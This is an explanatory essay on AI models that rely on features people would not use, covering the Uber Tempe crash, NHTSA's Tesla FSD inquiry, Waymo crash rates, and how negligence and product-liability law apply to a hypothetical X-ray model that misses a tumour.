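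The lack of documented injuries is weak evidence of safety. When a model misses a disease, the record may show only that the diagnosis came late. To attribute the delay to a shortcut, someone would have to keep the original image and the exact version of the model, suspect a particular feature, and test whether the model's answer changes when that feature is removed. Hospitals have little reason to do this for a single case, so some injuries from shortcuts could go unrecognised.

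## Driving: when a vehicle does not perceive what a driver would

A test car with automated driving software keeps a log of what the software detected and planned from moment to moment. After a crash, investigators can use the log to find out how the software interpreted the scene, which is the kind of information hospital records rarely contain. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, did this for a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A Volvo running experimental Uber software struck and killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across the road.

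### From sensor to brake

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes an Uber car with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Uber's software combined data from these sensors to detect objects and labelled each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other".

The label determined the object's goal, meaning how such an object would normally move. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally follow the lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. The software predicted an object's path from its goal and its tracking history, the list of places where the sensors had already detected it. If that path crossed the car's own, the car changed speed or direction.

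Software can mislabel an object because it relies on different features than people do, and a wrong label then affects every later step in this chain. But Uber's engineers also made choices about the later steps. Their software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk, although it could still predict such a path from a person's movement if it kept labelling the person a pedestrian. The software also ignored an object's tracking history whenever the object's label changed.

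Suppose a pedestrian is 0, 1.4 and 2.8 metres from the kerb at one-second intervals. A second later, the pedestrian will probably be about 4.2 metres from it. If the software changes the pedestrian's label at the third reading and keeps only that position, it can't calculate a speed and in effect treats the pedestrian as stationary.

### The crash in Tempe

The crash happened just before 10 p.m. on a dry road with street lighting. The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected the woman, roughly 107 metres ahead. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's final report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

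| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
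| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and directly in its way |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier positions and usually treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough for the software to build a new record, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a car or a cyclist would, rather than cross the road.

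At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around her on the right. That would have worked for a stationary object, but she was walking from left to right. By 1.2 seconds it could no longer steer around her, and it detected an emergency for the first time. The car was then a little over 20 metres away.

Uber had designed the software to withhold braking for one second in an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The software did not alert the operator when this second began. When the second ended, even the hardest braking Uber allowed could not have prevented the crash, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the 39 mph impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

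### Perception, design and inattention

The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software did not label her a pedestrian, and it is unclear why. In one passage NTSB attributes the missing label to the lack of a crosswalk, which would mean that the software relied on crosswalks to recognise pedestrians, much as some image models rely on grass to recognise cows. Elsewhere NTSB says that the software could identify pedestrians but had no provision for their crossing away from a crosswalk. The log shows that the software failed to recognise something an attentive driver would have recognised, but not which features it used.

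The wrong label need not have been fatal. If the software had kept the woman's tracking history, it could have worked out that she was moving across the lanes, however it classified her.

The one-second delay was also a design choice, meant to prevent unnecessary hard braking, which could itself cause crashes. If the software checks for emergencies ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in 100,000 checks, a car that brakes at every alarm would brake hard for no reason about once every three hours. Uber relied on the operator instead, but it had cut the operators in each car from two to one about five months earlier, and its supervisors rarely checked the video of what operators were doing.

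Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a British research group, Thatcham Research, tested a standard car of the same model with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably. A system already on sale could therefore probably have prevented the collision or reduced the impact speed.

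After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It also removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation, the new software labelled the woman as a pedestrian when she was 88 metres away and braked in time. But Uber made these changes together, so the simulation does not show which of them would have saved her.

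The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond, enough to prevent the crash. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors were Uber's poor safety procedures and supervision, the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

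The hazard was familiar to Uber. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and its training course included such crossings.

### Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

Uber's sensors detected the woman, but a camera facing a low sun may record too little for any software to work with. A federal inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) centres on this problem. FSD relies only on cameras to steer, brake and accelerate, and the driver must supervise it. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, and it introduced software that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver.

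The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened the inquiry on 17 October 2024. It initially covered about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, a Tesla killed a pedestrian, and another involved an injury.

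On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation, and extended it to an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. By then it had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes it reviewed, the software either did not detect that the cameras were impaired or gave no warning until just before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

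These crashes reflect partly a limit of the sensor and partly a failure to recognise that limit. People can't see through fog either, but a careful driver notices the fog and slows down. FSD needs to do the same or warn the driver early enough. For the driver to stop before a stationary obstacle, the warning has to come at least this many seconds before the car would reach it:

t + v / (2a)

Here t is the driver's reaction time, v is the car's speed and a is its deceleration. At 65 mph (29 metres per second), with a reaction time of 2 seconds and firm braking at 7 metres per second squared, the answer is about 4.1 seconds, or 118 metres of road. If fog limits the view to 60 metres, a warning that waits until the obstacle is visible will come too late, so the software has to react to the fog itself.

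Tesla began work on an update to the warning software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also thinks gaps in Tesla's data may have led the company to under-report crashes, and the agency is examining six more incidents.

According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, sent to Tesla on 2 July 2026, drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they needed to intervene. The agency asked Tesla for everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", and asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

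Some of the questions would apply to any image classifier. The agency wants to know how many of the examples used to train and test the warning software showed fog, glare or dust, and how often the software was right and wrong. Software trained on few such examples could easily miss the conditions it is meant to detect.

The letter also asks whether Tesla's efforts to reduce needless braking led the software to miss more real hazards. On the same day, NHTSA closed a separate inquiry into needless braking that covered 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). A developer who makes a system slower to brake for false alarms may also make it slower to brake for real obstacles, as Uber did with its one-second delay.

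Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026, and the inquiry appears to still be open. Nine crashes do not show that FSD is worse than people in fog, since people crash in fog too. A comparison would require FSD's mileage in such conditions, but the agency has asked Tesla for FSD's total mileage without a breakdown by visibility. A separate inquiry into traffic violations by cars using FSD, described in Reuters' *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*, covers 2.88 million vehicles.

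### Altered road signs

Altered road signs are an older concern. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a network they had trained classified it as a speed-limit sign in most of the video frames from a moving car. Unlike most adversarial alterations, the stickers were easy to see, but a person would have taken them for graffiti. The network only classified pictures of signs and did not control a car.

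Two years later, researchers at the security company McAfee put a short strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign, and a 2016 Tesla read the limit as 85 mph and began to speed up. A newer version of the camera system did not make this mistake.

These results are too old to show how current cars would respond. A car may also have other information about a junction, such as a map. Uber's maps included the signs along its test routes. The crashes in the NTSB and NHTSA documents described here involved ordinary things, such as a pedestrian or a low sun, and no tampering. However, a few investigations can't show how often altered signs cause trouble elsewhere.

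### Supervising a car that fails in easy scenes

Uber and Tesla both relied on a person to catch the software's mistakes. The NTSB reviewed research on this task and concluded that people are very poor at it. They pay less attention to a machine that seldom fails, so they are worse at noticing when it does. Researchers call this automation complacency and have found it in aviation, air traffic control and simulated industrial work.

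Feature mismatch makes the task harder still, because drivers can't tell in advance which scenes need their attention. Suppose a driver watches closely in 90% of the scenes that look difficult and 50% of those that look easy, and catches every software error when watching closely and none otherwise. If 80% of the errors occur in difficult-looking scenes, the driver catches 82% of them. If 80% occur in easy-looking scenes, the driver catches only 58%. The number of uncaught errors more than doubles, even though the software makes the same number of errors in both cases.

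Drivers can normally see a stopped car ahead easily. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports an inquiry opened in September 2026 into openpilot, driver-assistance software that people can add to their own cars. In all five crashes, a car using openpilot hit a stopped vehicle. Three people died and 11 were injured. The causes are not yet clear, and the drivers may have been distracted, but a driver who trusts the software has little reason to expect trouble when the vehicle ahead is easy to see.

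Public claims about a system also affect how closely drivers watch it. NHTSA questioned Tesla over 15 public statements, including Elon Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", made in reply to a post about fog, rain and direct sunlight. Tesla's website says FSD "Drives for You", with a footnote that the driver must actively supervise it. A driver who believes that FSD drives for them may not take over when fog appears.

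Companies can make supervision easier. After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. This helps with distraction, but attentive drivers still need time to realise that the software has misread a scene that looks normal to them. A second automatic system, such as Volvo's emergency braking, doesn't depend on the driver's attention, and it is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the driving software.

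### What fleet crash rates can show

Driverless taxis have no supervisor in the car, so their crash rates measure the system itself. A supervised fleet's record is harder to interpret because it leaves out the errors that operators corrected. Apart from the Tempe crash, Uber's cars had 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the Uber car. An Uber car hit something in only two, and in one of those the operator had taken over to avoid an oncoming vehicle. Before Tempe, these figures would have suggested that the cars drove cautiously, but they didn't show how the software would respond when an object's label kept changing.

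The best-known evidence on driverless cars comes from Waymo, which runs taxis in several American cities. In 2025 its own researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January of that year, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injury or death. The 85% figure is less certain because it rests on very few crashes. Waymo's fleet and software have changed since then.

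Deaths are too rare for a comparison of this size. American drivers are involved in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet has had no deaths at all, the distance it must cover to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below r deaths per mile is

ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r

If r is 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, that is about 250 million miles, and more if anyone dies. The developer will probably change the software many times before the fleet drives that far.

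We can infer little about FSD from Waymo's results, because Waymo's cars use lidar and radar as well as cameras and drive only in areas the company has chosen. Waymo's cars have also made some mistakes that people usually wouldn't. In May 2025 the company recalled the software in about 1,200 cars after some had run into gates and chains, which a competent driver would normally see and avoid.

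## Negligence: can anyone foresee an error no human would make?

Under negligence law, people who fail to take reasonable care must pay for the harm that results. It is the usual basis for suing a careless doctor or driver, and an injured person can also use it to sue a company that developed a model or a hospital that deployed one. If the model relied on a feature no person would use, the defendant may argue that nobody could have foreseen the error. Most scholarship on whether this argument should succeed concerns American law, which differs between states.

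### What an injured person has to prove

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) divides an American negligence claim into five elements. The defendant must have owed the injured person a duty of care and breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would have. There must be an injury, and the breach must be a factual cause of it, which usually means that the injury would not have happened without the breach. The breach must also be a proximate cause, meaning that its link to the injury is close enough for liability to be fair. A judge decides whether there was a duty, and a jury usually decides breach and proximate cause.

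Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person could have anticipated it. Foreseeability can matter for duty, breach and proximate cause. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard accidentally knocked down a package. It contained fireworks, which exploded and injured a woman some distance away. New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty, because nobody could have foreseen that the guard's act would endanger her.

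A jury decides breach by considering the risk the defendant created, not the exact injury. Abungu repeats an example of two friends who drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they are equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same dangers. The jury should also consider only what the defendant knew or should have known at the time. Proximate cause requires an injury of the same general kind as the risk that made the conduct careless.

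### One missed tumour, three defendants

Suppose a company trains a model to find lung tumours, using X-rays from two hospitals. One is a cancer centre whose technicians place a distinctive metal marker beside the patient, and most of the tumours in the data come from there. The model learns to treat the marker as a sign of cancer. A third hospital buys the model, but its markers look different, so the model gives the hospital's patients scores that are too low. The model classifies one patient's X-ray as clear, and the radiologist agrees after a quick look. A year later another doctor finds the tumour, which has become much harder to treat.

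The developer's duty is fairly easy to establish. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, says that software developers typically have a duty to make their software reliable and to tell users how to use it safely. The dispute would be about breach. A jury would want to know whether the company had tested the model on X-rays from hospitals that supplied none of the training data, and whether it had told buyers about any drop in accuracy. Zech and colleagues published their findings about pneumonia and hospital markers in 2018, so a company that trained its model later would find it hard to explain why it had not tested for reliance on such markers. A high average score would not settle the matter because, as Herbosch points out, no single measure captures how good a model is, and a missed tumour usually does more harm than a false alarm.

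The hospital chose the model and decided how its staff would use it. In Herbosch's account, whoever deploys a system has to pick one that suits the task and supervise it. Before relying on the model, the hospital could have tested it on a few hundred of its own past X-rays with known diagnoses. Choosing a model that beats doctors on average can still be careless if the model is outdated and worse than others the hospital could reasonably have bought. The hospital also has to reconsider its choice as evidence comes in, for instance if its radiologists keep finding tumours in images the model has cleared.

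A court would compare the radiologist with a reasonably competent radiologist in the same circumstances. According to Herbosch, using AI doesn't raise this standard. The radiologist didn't need to know about markers to catch the error, because the tumour was in the image. If a competent radiologist would have seen it, the model's report doesn't excuse missing it. If the tumour was so faint that a competent radiologist could have missed it, the radiologist probably did nothing wrong, and the patient would have to sue the hospital or the developer.

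### Errors that a careful user cannot detect

*Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) argues that users of many AI tools could not prevent harm by taking more care. Selbst distinguishes tools that copy human abilities from tools meant to exceed them. The vision system in an automated car detects dogs, buses and crosswalks, which people also recognise, so a person can check its answers. Many tools in medicine, finance and computer security are meant to find patterns that people can't. If such a tool suggests a rare diagnosis that a doctor had not considered, the doctor has no sound basis for accepting or rejecting it, and a doctor who could reliably second-guess the tool would have little need for it.

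A wrong diagnosis may be discovered only when it harms the patient. When the error is in the choice of treatment for a particular patient, even harm may not reveal it, because nobody can observe how that patient would have done on a different treatment.

Selbst reaches this conclusion because, in negligence, a court can find a breach only if more care would have prevented the harm. If a user can't tell the tool's errors from its successes, the court can judge only the decision to use it, which is reasonable if the tool reduces errors overall. The injured person then has no claim against the user unless courts impose strict liability (liability without fault) and make users pay for every error. Selbst thinks courts are unlikely to prefer that.

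AI could therefore reduce the number of injuries while leaving a larger share of the injured without compensation. Suppose that doctors in a region miss 100 tumours a year, 30 of them through carelessness, and that only those 30 patients can recover damages. With a good model, the doctors miss 60, and just five of those misses are anyone's fault. The number of uncompensated patients falls from 70 to 55, but the share of injured patients who can recover damages also falls, from 30% to 8%.

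Selbst accepts that some errors will become easier to recognise. A model built to predict deaths from pneumonia learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk, probably because they sought help early and hospitals treated them urgently. The researchers had designed the model so that people could inspect its rules, and doctors could see that this one made no medical sense. But if the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer, they would not have known what to think. Experience can also help, as it did at Duke University's hospitals, where staff gradually developed a sense of how to work with a tool that detects sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

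The missed tumour does not fit neatly into either of Selbst's categories. Finding tumours is a human task, and a radiologist can check the model's answer against the image. But the model relies on a feature no radiologist would use, so the radiologist can't tell which answers need checking. Reading every image in full would solve this, but it would take up the time the model was supposed to save. Selbst's argument applies more fully to a tool like CXR Lung-Risk, which predicts cancer years ahead, when there may be no tumour to look for.

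A person supervising an automated car can recognise an error but may not have time to prevent the crash, as in Tempe. According to Selbst, courts could either require extraordinary attention from these drivers, which would lead fewer people to use the technology, or require only what an average driver can manage, which would leave more injured people uncompensated. Herbosch favours slightly relaxing the standard for people who supervise routine, repetitive tasks, since nobody can stay fully alert for long.

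### The particular error or the type of error

Herbosch thinks the worry about foreseeability comes from treating AI as more exceptional than it is. A defendant needs to foresee only the category of harm, and everyone knows that a diagnostic tool can produce a wrong diagnosis. Gabriel Weil takes a similar position on proximate cause. According to Abungu, Weil wants courts to hold developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm was unexpected.

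Selbst agrees that the category of harm and the people a diagnostic tool might injure are foreseeable, but disagrees with Herbosch about breach. Selbst argues that the user chooses to use the tool before the error occurs and can do nothing about that error. Herbosch argues that users keep choosing to rely on the tool, so a court can ask at any point whether this is still reasonable. Herbosch's view is more convincing when the user could have learned something between adopting the tool and the injury, as the hospital in the example could have, but the problem Selbst identifies remains when there was nothing to learn.

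Research on shortcuts strengthens Herbosch's case against developers and hospitals. Nobody may have predicted that this model would rely on this marker. But researchers have documented the same type of failure with hospital markers, surgical ink and sensor faults, and one test can reveal many different shortcuts. This affects the calculation that Herbosch recommends, a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

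B < P · L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the harm.

In deciding whether the hospital should test the model on its own X-rays, P should be the chance that the model relies on any of the shortcuts the test would reveal, because the hospital would be paying for protection against all of them at once. Suppose the test would cost $40,000 and an undetected shortcut would do $2 million of harm. The test would reveal this marker and most other shortcuts that fail at this hospital, such as the edges of the image or the noise of a certain machine. If the chance that the model relies on at least one of them is 5%, P · L is $100,000, and skipping the test is negligent. If P covered only this marker, with a chance of one in 1,000, P · L would be only $2,000, and skipping the test would look reasonable.

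*The Foreseeability Paradox* (Rane, 2026) proposes that courts ask whether each party behaved responsibly given what it knew about the system's tendencies. By that standard, a developer who has read the research on shortcuts would bear more responsibility than a radiologist who has read only the user manual.

Even so, a developer can do everything reasonable and still miss a shortcut. The model that detects chest tubes instead of collapsed lungs, for example, could pass tests at many hospitals. If it then missed a patient's collapsed lung, the patient might have no negligence claim against anyone. Selbst's conclusion about uncompensated patients therefore holds for shortcuts that careful testing misses, but it is much less persuasive for those that a standard test would have exposed.

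### Doubts about the doctrine itself

Some scholars think existing law is inadequate even if courts define foreseeability broadly. Rachum-Twaig (2020), in *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?*, argues that AI-based robots are unforeseeable by design, since a developer who could predict every choice would not need AI. Rachum-Twaig concedes that foreseeing the type of harm is usually enough, and that an automated car that runs a red light causes a foreseeable type. Rachum-Twaig worries more about advanced robots that could cause almost any type of harm, because if courts call all of it foreseeable, the requirement no longer limits liability. Karnow (2013), in *The application of traditional tort theory to embodied machine intelligence*, also considers negligence and strict liability "likely insufficient" for autonomous robots, but defines "autonomous" so narrowly that the drones of the time did not qualify.

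These doubts hardly apply to the case of the missed tumour, because a model that reads X-rays can cause harm by missing disease or raising false alarms, and both are familiar. The doubts matter more for general-purpose AI agents, which companies now deploy for a wide range of tasks.

Rachum-Twaig's proposed remedy is useful for narrow models too. Makers and operators would have to monitor their products, build in an emergency brake, and provide continuing support and software fixes. If they failed to do so, courts would presume negligence; otherwise, the injured person would have to prove it in the usual way. Monitoring could have revealed that the X-ray model found fewer tumours at the new hospital than at the old ones, without anyone having to guess why.

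### Opacity as the developer's choice

Abungu argues that the opacity of AI, which many scholars treat as a fact of nature that makes fault hard to find, results from developers' decisions about what to leave out of a design. An engineer who designs a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, but leaves open where the beans come from. AI developers similarly specify the inputs and the goal and let training find the rules. They accept, in return for higher accuracy, that they will not understand those rules. Abungu says it would be unfair for them to escape liability because of unpredictability that they built in.

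The proposed change concerns duty. In some states, judges decide whether there was a duty by asking whether the particular injury was foreseeable, and they can dismiss a claim before a jury hears it. In Abungu's example, an AI agent that schedules hospital operations wrongly gives a heart patient low priority, and the patient dies. The developer could argue that nobody could have anticipated this exact failure, which arose from how the agent's planning interacted with the hospital's data. Under Abungu's rule, the judge would ask only whether the agent had caused a personal injury through misuse, malfunction or misalignment (pursuing goals its developers did not intend). If so, the claim would go ahead, and the developer could still argue that it had taken reasonable care.

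Abungu limits the rule to AI agents that work with little or no human oversight, so it would not cover a model that reports to a radiologist. The reasoning would still help the patient with the missed tumour in a state where courts ask whether the particular injury was foreseeable. There, the developer could argue that nobody had foreseen a model mistaking a metal marker for cancer, but a judge who considered categories of injury would ask whether missed disease was foreseeable. The proposal would change little in states such as Arizona and Wisconsin, where courts no longer consider foreseeability when deciding on duty.

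The argument about opacity is weaker for images than for some other data. Abungu notes that developers could choose more transparent designs, such as simple decision trees, but these are often less accurate. A transparent model that misses more tumours would injure more people, so choosing an opaque one may be the careful decision. It is easier to criticise the company in the example for its data and testing, since it took its training data from two hospitals with very different cancer rates and may not have tested the model anywhere else. The company could have found the problem even in an opaque model. Zech, DeGrave and their colleagues detected shortcuts in opaque networks by testing them on new data or altered images.

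Abungu also answers the objection that more liability would discourage useful innovation. The rule covers only personal injuries, and a developer who tests and monitors a system carefully can still win on breach or proximate cause. This also means the rule does not guarantee compensation. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of Weil's argument, names the need to prove negligence itself as one of two main ways current law falls short.

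### Following or overriding the model

A radiologist who disagrees with a model can be wrong to override it or wrong to defer to it. Herbosch advises doctors to confirm a model's findings with their own expertise and, when unsure, to consider why it might have reached its conclusion. A doctor who uses a model as a second check on their own full reading is more careful than one who uses no model. Relying entirely on the model is harder to defend. But where properly supervised AI clearly outperforms people, a doctor may be negligent for not using it.

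Two experiments have examined how jurors might judge such decisions. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one in which more than 1,300 participants considered two invented lawsuits. In the first lawsuit, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the second, a radiologist had missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who died after a delay in treatment. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions, one without AI and four with different information about what an AI system had found.

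Participants were more likely to hold the radiologist liable if the AI had detected the abnormality. When the AI had missed it too, the radiologist gained little protection, according to a summary by the podcast Code & Cure. The radiologist in the missed-tumour example therefore could not expect much sympathy for having agreed with the model.

AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants judged radiologists who had disagreed with the AI less severely when told how often it was wrong. A juror who knows only that the AI found a brain bleed may think the radiologist ignored a reliable warning, even if most of the AI's warnings are false. For example, if 10 of 1,000 patients have a bleed, and a model detects 90% of bleeds but also flags 10% of healthy patients, it will flag nine patients with a bleed and 99 without one. Only one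 flag in 12 is correct.

The second experiment tested whether a radiologist's workflow affects jurors' decisions. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that nearly 300 mock jurors considered a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. The radiologist either read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, or read it twice, first without the AI's result and then with it. Jurors were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient after a single reading than after two, according to Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) and an interview with the lead author, Michael Bernstein, in the health-care publication AJMC (2026). Bernstein pointed out that reading twice takes longer, so hospitals have to weigh speed against legal risk.

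The injury and the radiologist's mistake were the same in both versions. Jurors may reasonably have seen two readings as a sign of greater care, but the result also means a hospital could reduce its legal risk without catching more bleeds. According to a separate AJMC article, nobody knows whether a second reading reduces liability when the AI also misses the abnormality.

Both experiments used short invented cases, while a real jury would hear expert witnesses and argue about the evidence. The experiments also covered only missed disease. A radiologist who expects jurors to punish doctors for ignoring a warning has a reason to follow up every warning, including those that come from a shortcut. Following up every warning from the melanoma detector that reacted to surgical ink would mean removing many harmless moles.

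### Proving what caused the error

A patient who establishes duty and breach still has to prove causation. Lior (2024) observes in *Holding AI Accountable* that scholars of AI liability have largely avoided the subject because it is hard to decide whether AI caused an accident or was merely involved in it.

In the missed-tumour case, the patient would have to show that a proper test would have revealed the model's weakness, and that the developer would then have corrected the model or warned the hospital. The patient would also have to show that the corrected model would have found this tumour, or that a radiologist who had been warned would have looked more closely, and that earlier treatment would have made a difference.

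If the developer still has the version of the model that read the patient's X-ray, an expert could repeat DeGrave's marker swap on that X-ray to find out whether the marker caused the error. But the patient may not need to identify the feature if the developer skipped a test that would have shown poor accuracy at new hospitals.

It is harder to show that a sound model would have found the tumour, since every model misses some. Let s be the share of tumours that the faulty model detects and t the share that a sound one would detect. If the sound model finds everything the faulty one finds, it would also find this share of the tumours that the faulty one missed:

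(t − s) / (1 − s)

A civil claimant normally has to show that a claim is more likely than not to be true, meaning a probability above 50%. In the table, the faulty model gives a wrong all-clear to 40 of 100 patients with tumours.

| Sound model detects | Missed tumours it would have found | Probability for each patient | Result on these figures alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 15 of 40 | 37.5% | All 40 patients lose |
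| 85% | 25 of 40 | 62.5% | All 40 patients win |

In the first row, 15 patients with a good claim receive no compensation. In the second, the developer pays 15 patients whose tumours a sound model would also have missed.

Evidence about the individual image can be more useful than these averages. An expert can run a corrected model on the patient's X-ray, whereas a doctor can't read a scan again as if for the first time. But networks that differ only in their random starting weights can make different errors, so each side might find one that supports its case. It would be fairer to train many corrected models in the same way and count how many find the tumour.

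Some negligence claims don't require this analysis. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case Herbosch cites, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot misinformed a customer about a refund. The correct policy was on the airline's website, so the customer didn't have to explain how the chatbot had gone wrong.

Courts have also helped claimants when the defendant's carelessness left them without evidence. Abungu cites *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), in which a father and son drowned in a pool that had no lifeguard. Nobody saw how it happened, and California's Supreme Court required the hotel to prove that the lack of a lifeguard had not caused the deaths. Herbosch regards accurate logs as part of careful development, so a patient could make a similar argument against a developer that kept no record of its model's versions and performance.

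In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes that courts go further for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots, and adopt a malfunction doctrine in negligence. Product liability already has such a doctrine, which lets a claimant rely on the failure itself as evidence of a defect. If courts extended it to medical models, an error no careful human would make could help the patient's claim. A model that clears an X-ray showing a large, obvious tumour appears to have malfunctioned, whatever feature it used. A patient whose tumour was so faint that many radiologists would have missed it could not use this argument.

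## Product liability and safety rules: the standard a model must meet

An injured person who can't prove negligence may still have a claim under product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products. The claimant has to show that the product was defective, but usually not that anyone was careless. Product liability therefore needs a standard for the product itself, as does safety regulation. That standard is hard to set for a model that makes fewer mistakes than people but different ones.

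American law recognises defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. A manufacturing defect affects only units that differ from the maker's plan, such as one car with a cracked brake disc. A design defect is present in every unit and makes the product less safe than the law requires. Every copy of a trained model is the same, so a shortcut is normally a design defect. A maker can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger, but it can't warn of a shortcut it hasn't found.

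### Two tests for a design defect

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the two tests Florida courts use to decide whether a design is defective. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a way the maker could foresee. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without that alternative. Neither test requires a product that can never hurt anyone. Some states rely mainly on one of the two tests.

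Suppose a driverless car hits a fire engine parked across its lane in clear daylight, although cars of its type crash less often than human drivers do. Jurors applying the consumer-expectations test would probably find a defect, without needing to understand neural networks. California's standard jury instruction, Justia's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*, cites rulings that even a complex product can fail so badly that ordinary people recognise the defect from common experience. The test depends on whether consumers can form minimum expectations about that kind of failure, and they surely expect a car not to drive into a fire engine.

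The manufacturer could reply that it promised its customers fewer crashes overall and kept that promise. Expectations are also easy to raise with advertising or lower with warnings, though a pedestrian may have seen neither. For some models, people have no clear expectations. A patient may expect a model to find a large tumour, but few could say how faint a tumour it should find.

The risk-utility test avoids these problems but requires much more evidence. In a case reported by Insurance Journal (January 2026), a driver blamed a crash on her Tesla's touchscreen. She named no expert and offered no evidence that a safer screen was feasible, so the judge ruled for Tesla without a trial. Self-driving technology is so new that a claimant may struggle to show that a safer design existed when the maker built the car, according to an article in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper.

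For a trained model, the alternative design might be the same network retrained with more pictures of parked fire engines, or a second detector that makes different mistakes. Unlike adding a guard to a saw, retraining a network can change how it behaves in scenes that have nothing to do with fire engines. The claimant's expert therefore has to show that the new version would have avoided this crash without causing more crashes elsewhere. An expert could test this by running both versions on the same recorded drives, but the manufacturer holds the recordings.

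### Sixty deaths instead of a hundred

Suppose human drivers would cause 100 deaths over a certain distance, and a driverless fleet causes 60 over the same distance, including 20 that any driver would easily have avoided. If human drivers would also have caused the other 40, the fleet has prevented 60 deaths and added 20.

Under the consumer-expectations test, the families of those 20 people have strong claims, while the other 40 families have weaker ones. Under the risk-utility test, the result depends on what else the manufacturer could have built. The table compares the fleet with two possible retrained versions. Both nearly eliminate the easily avoided deaths, but they also brake for hazards that aren't there, and other vehicles run into them.

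| Version of the software | Easily avoided deaths | Other deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As sold | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Retrained, few false alarms | 2 | 43 | 45 |
| Retrained, many false alarms | 2 | 65 | 67 |

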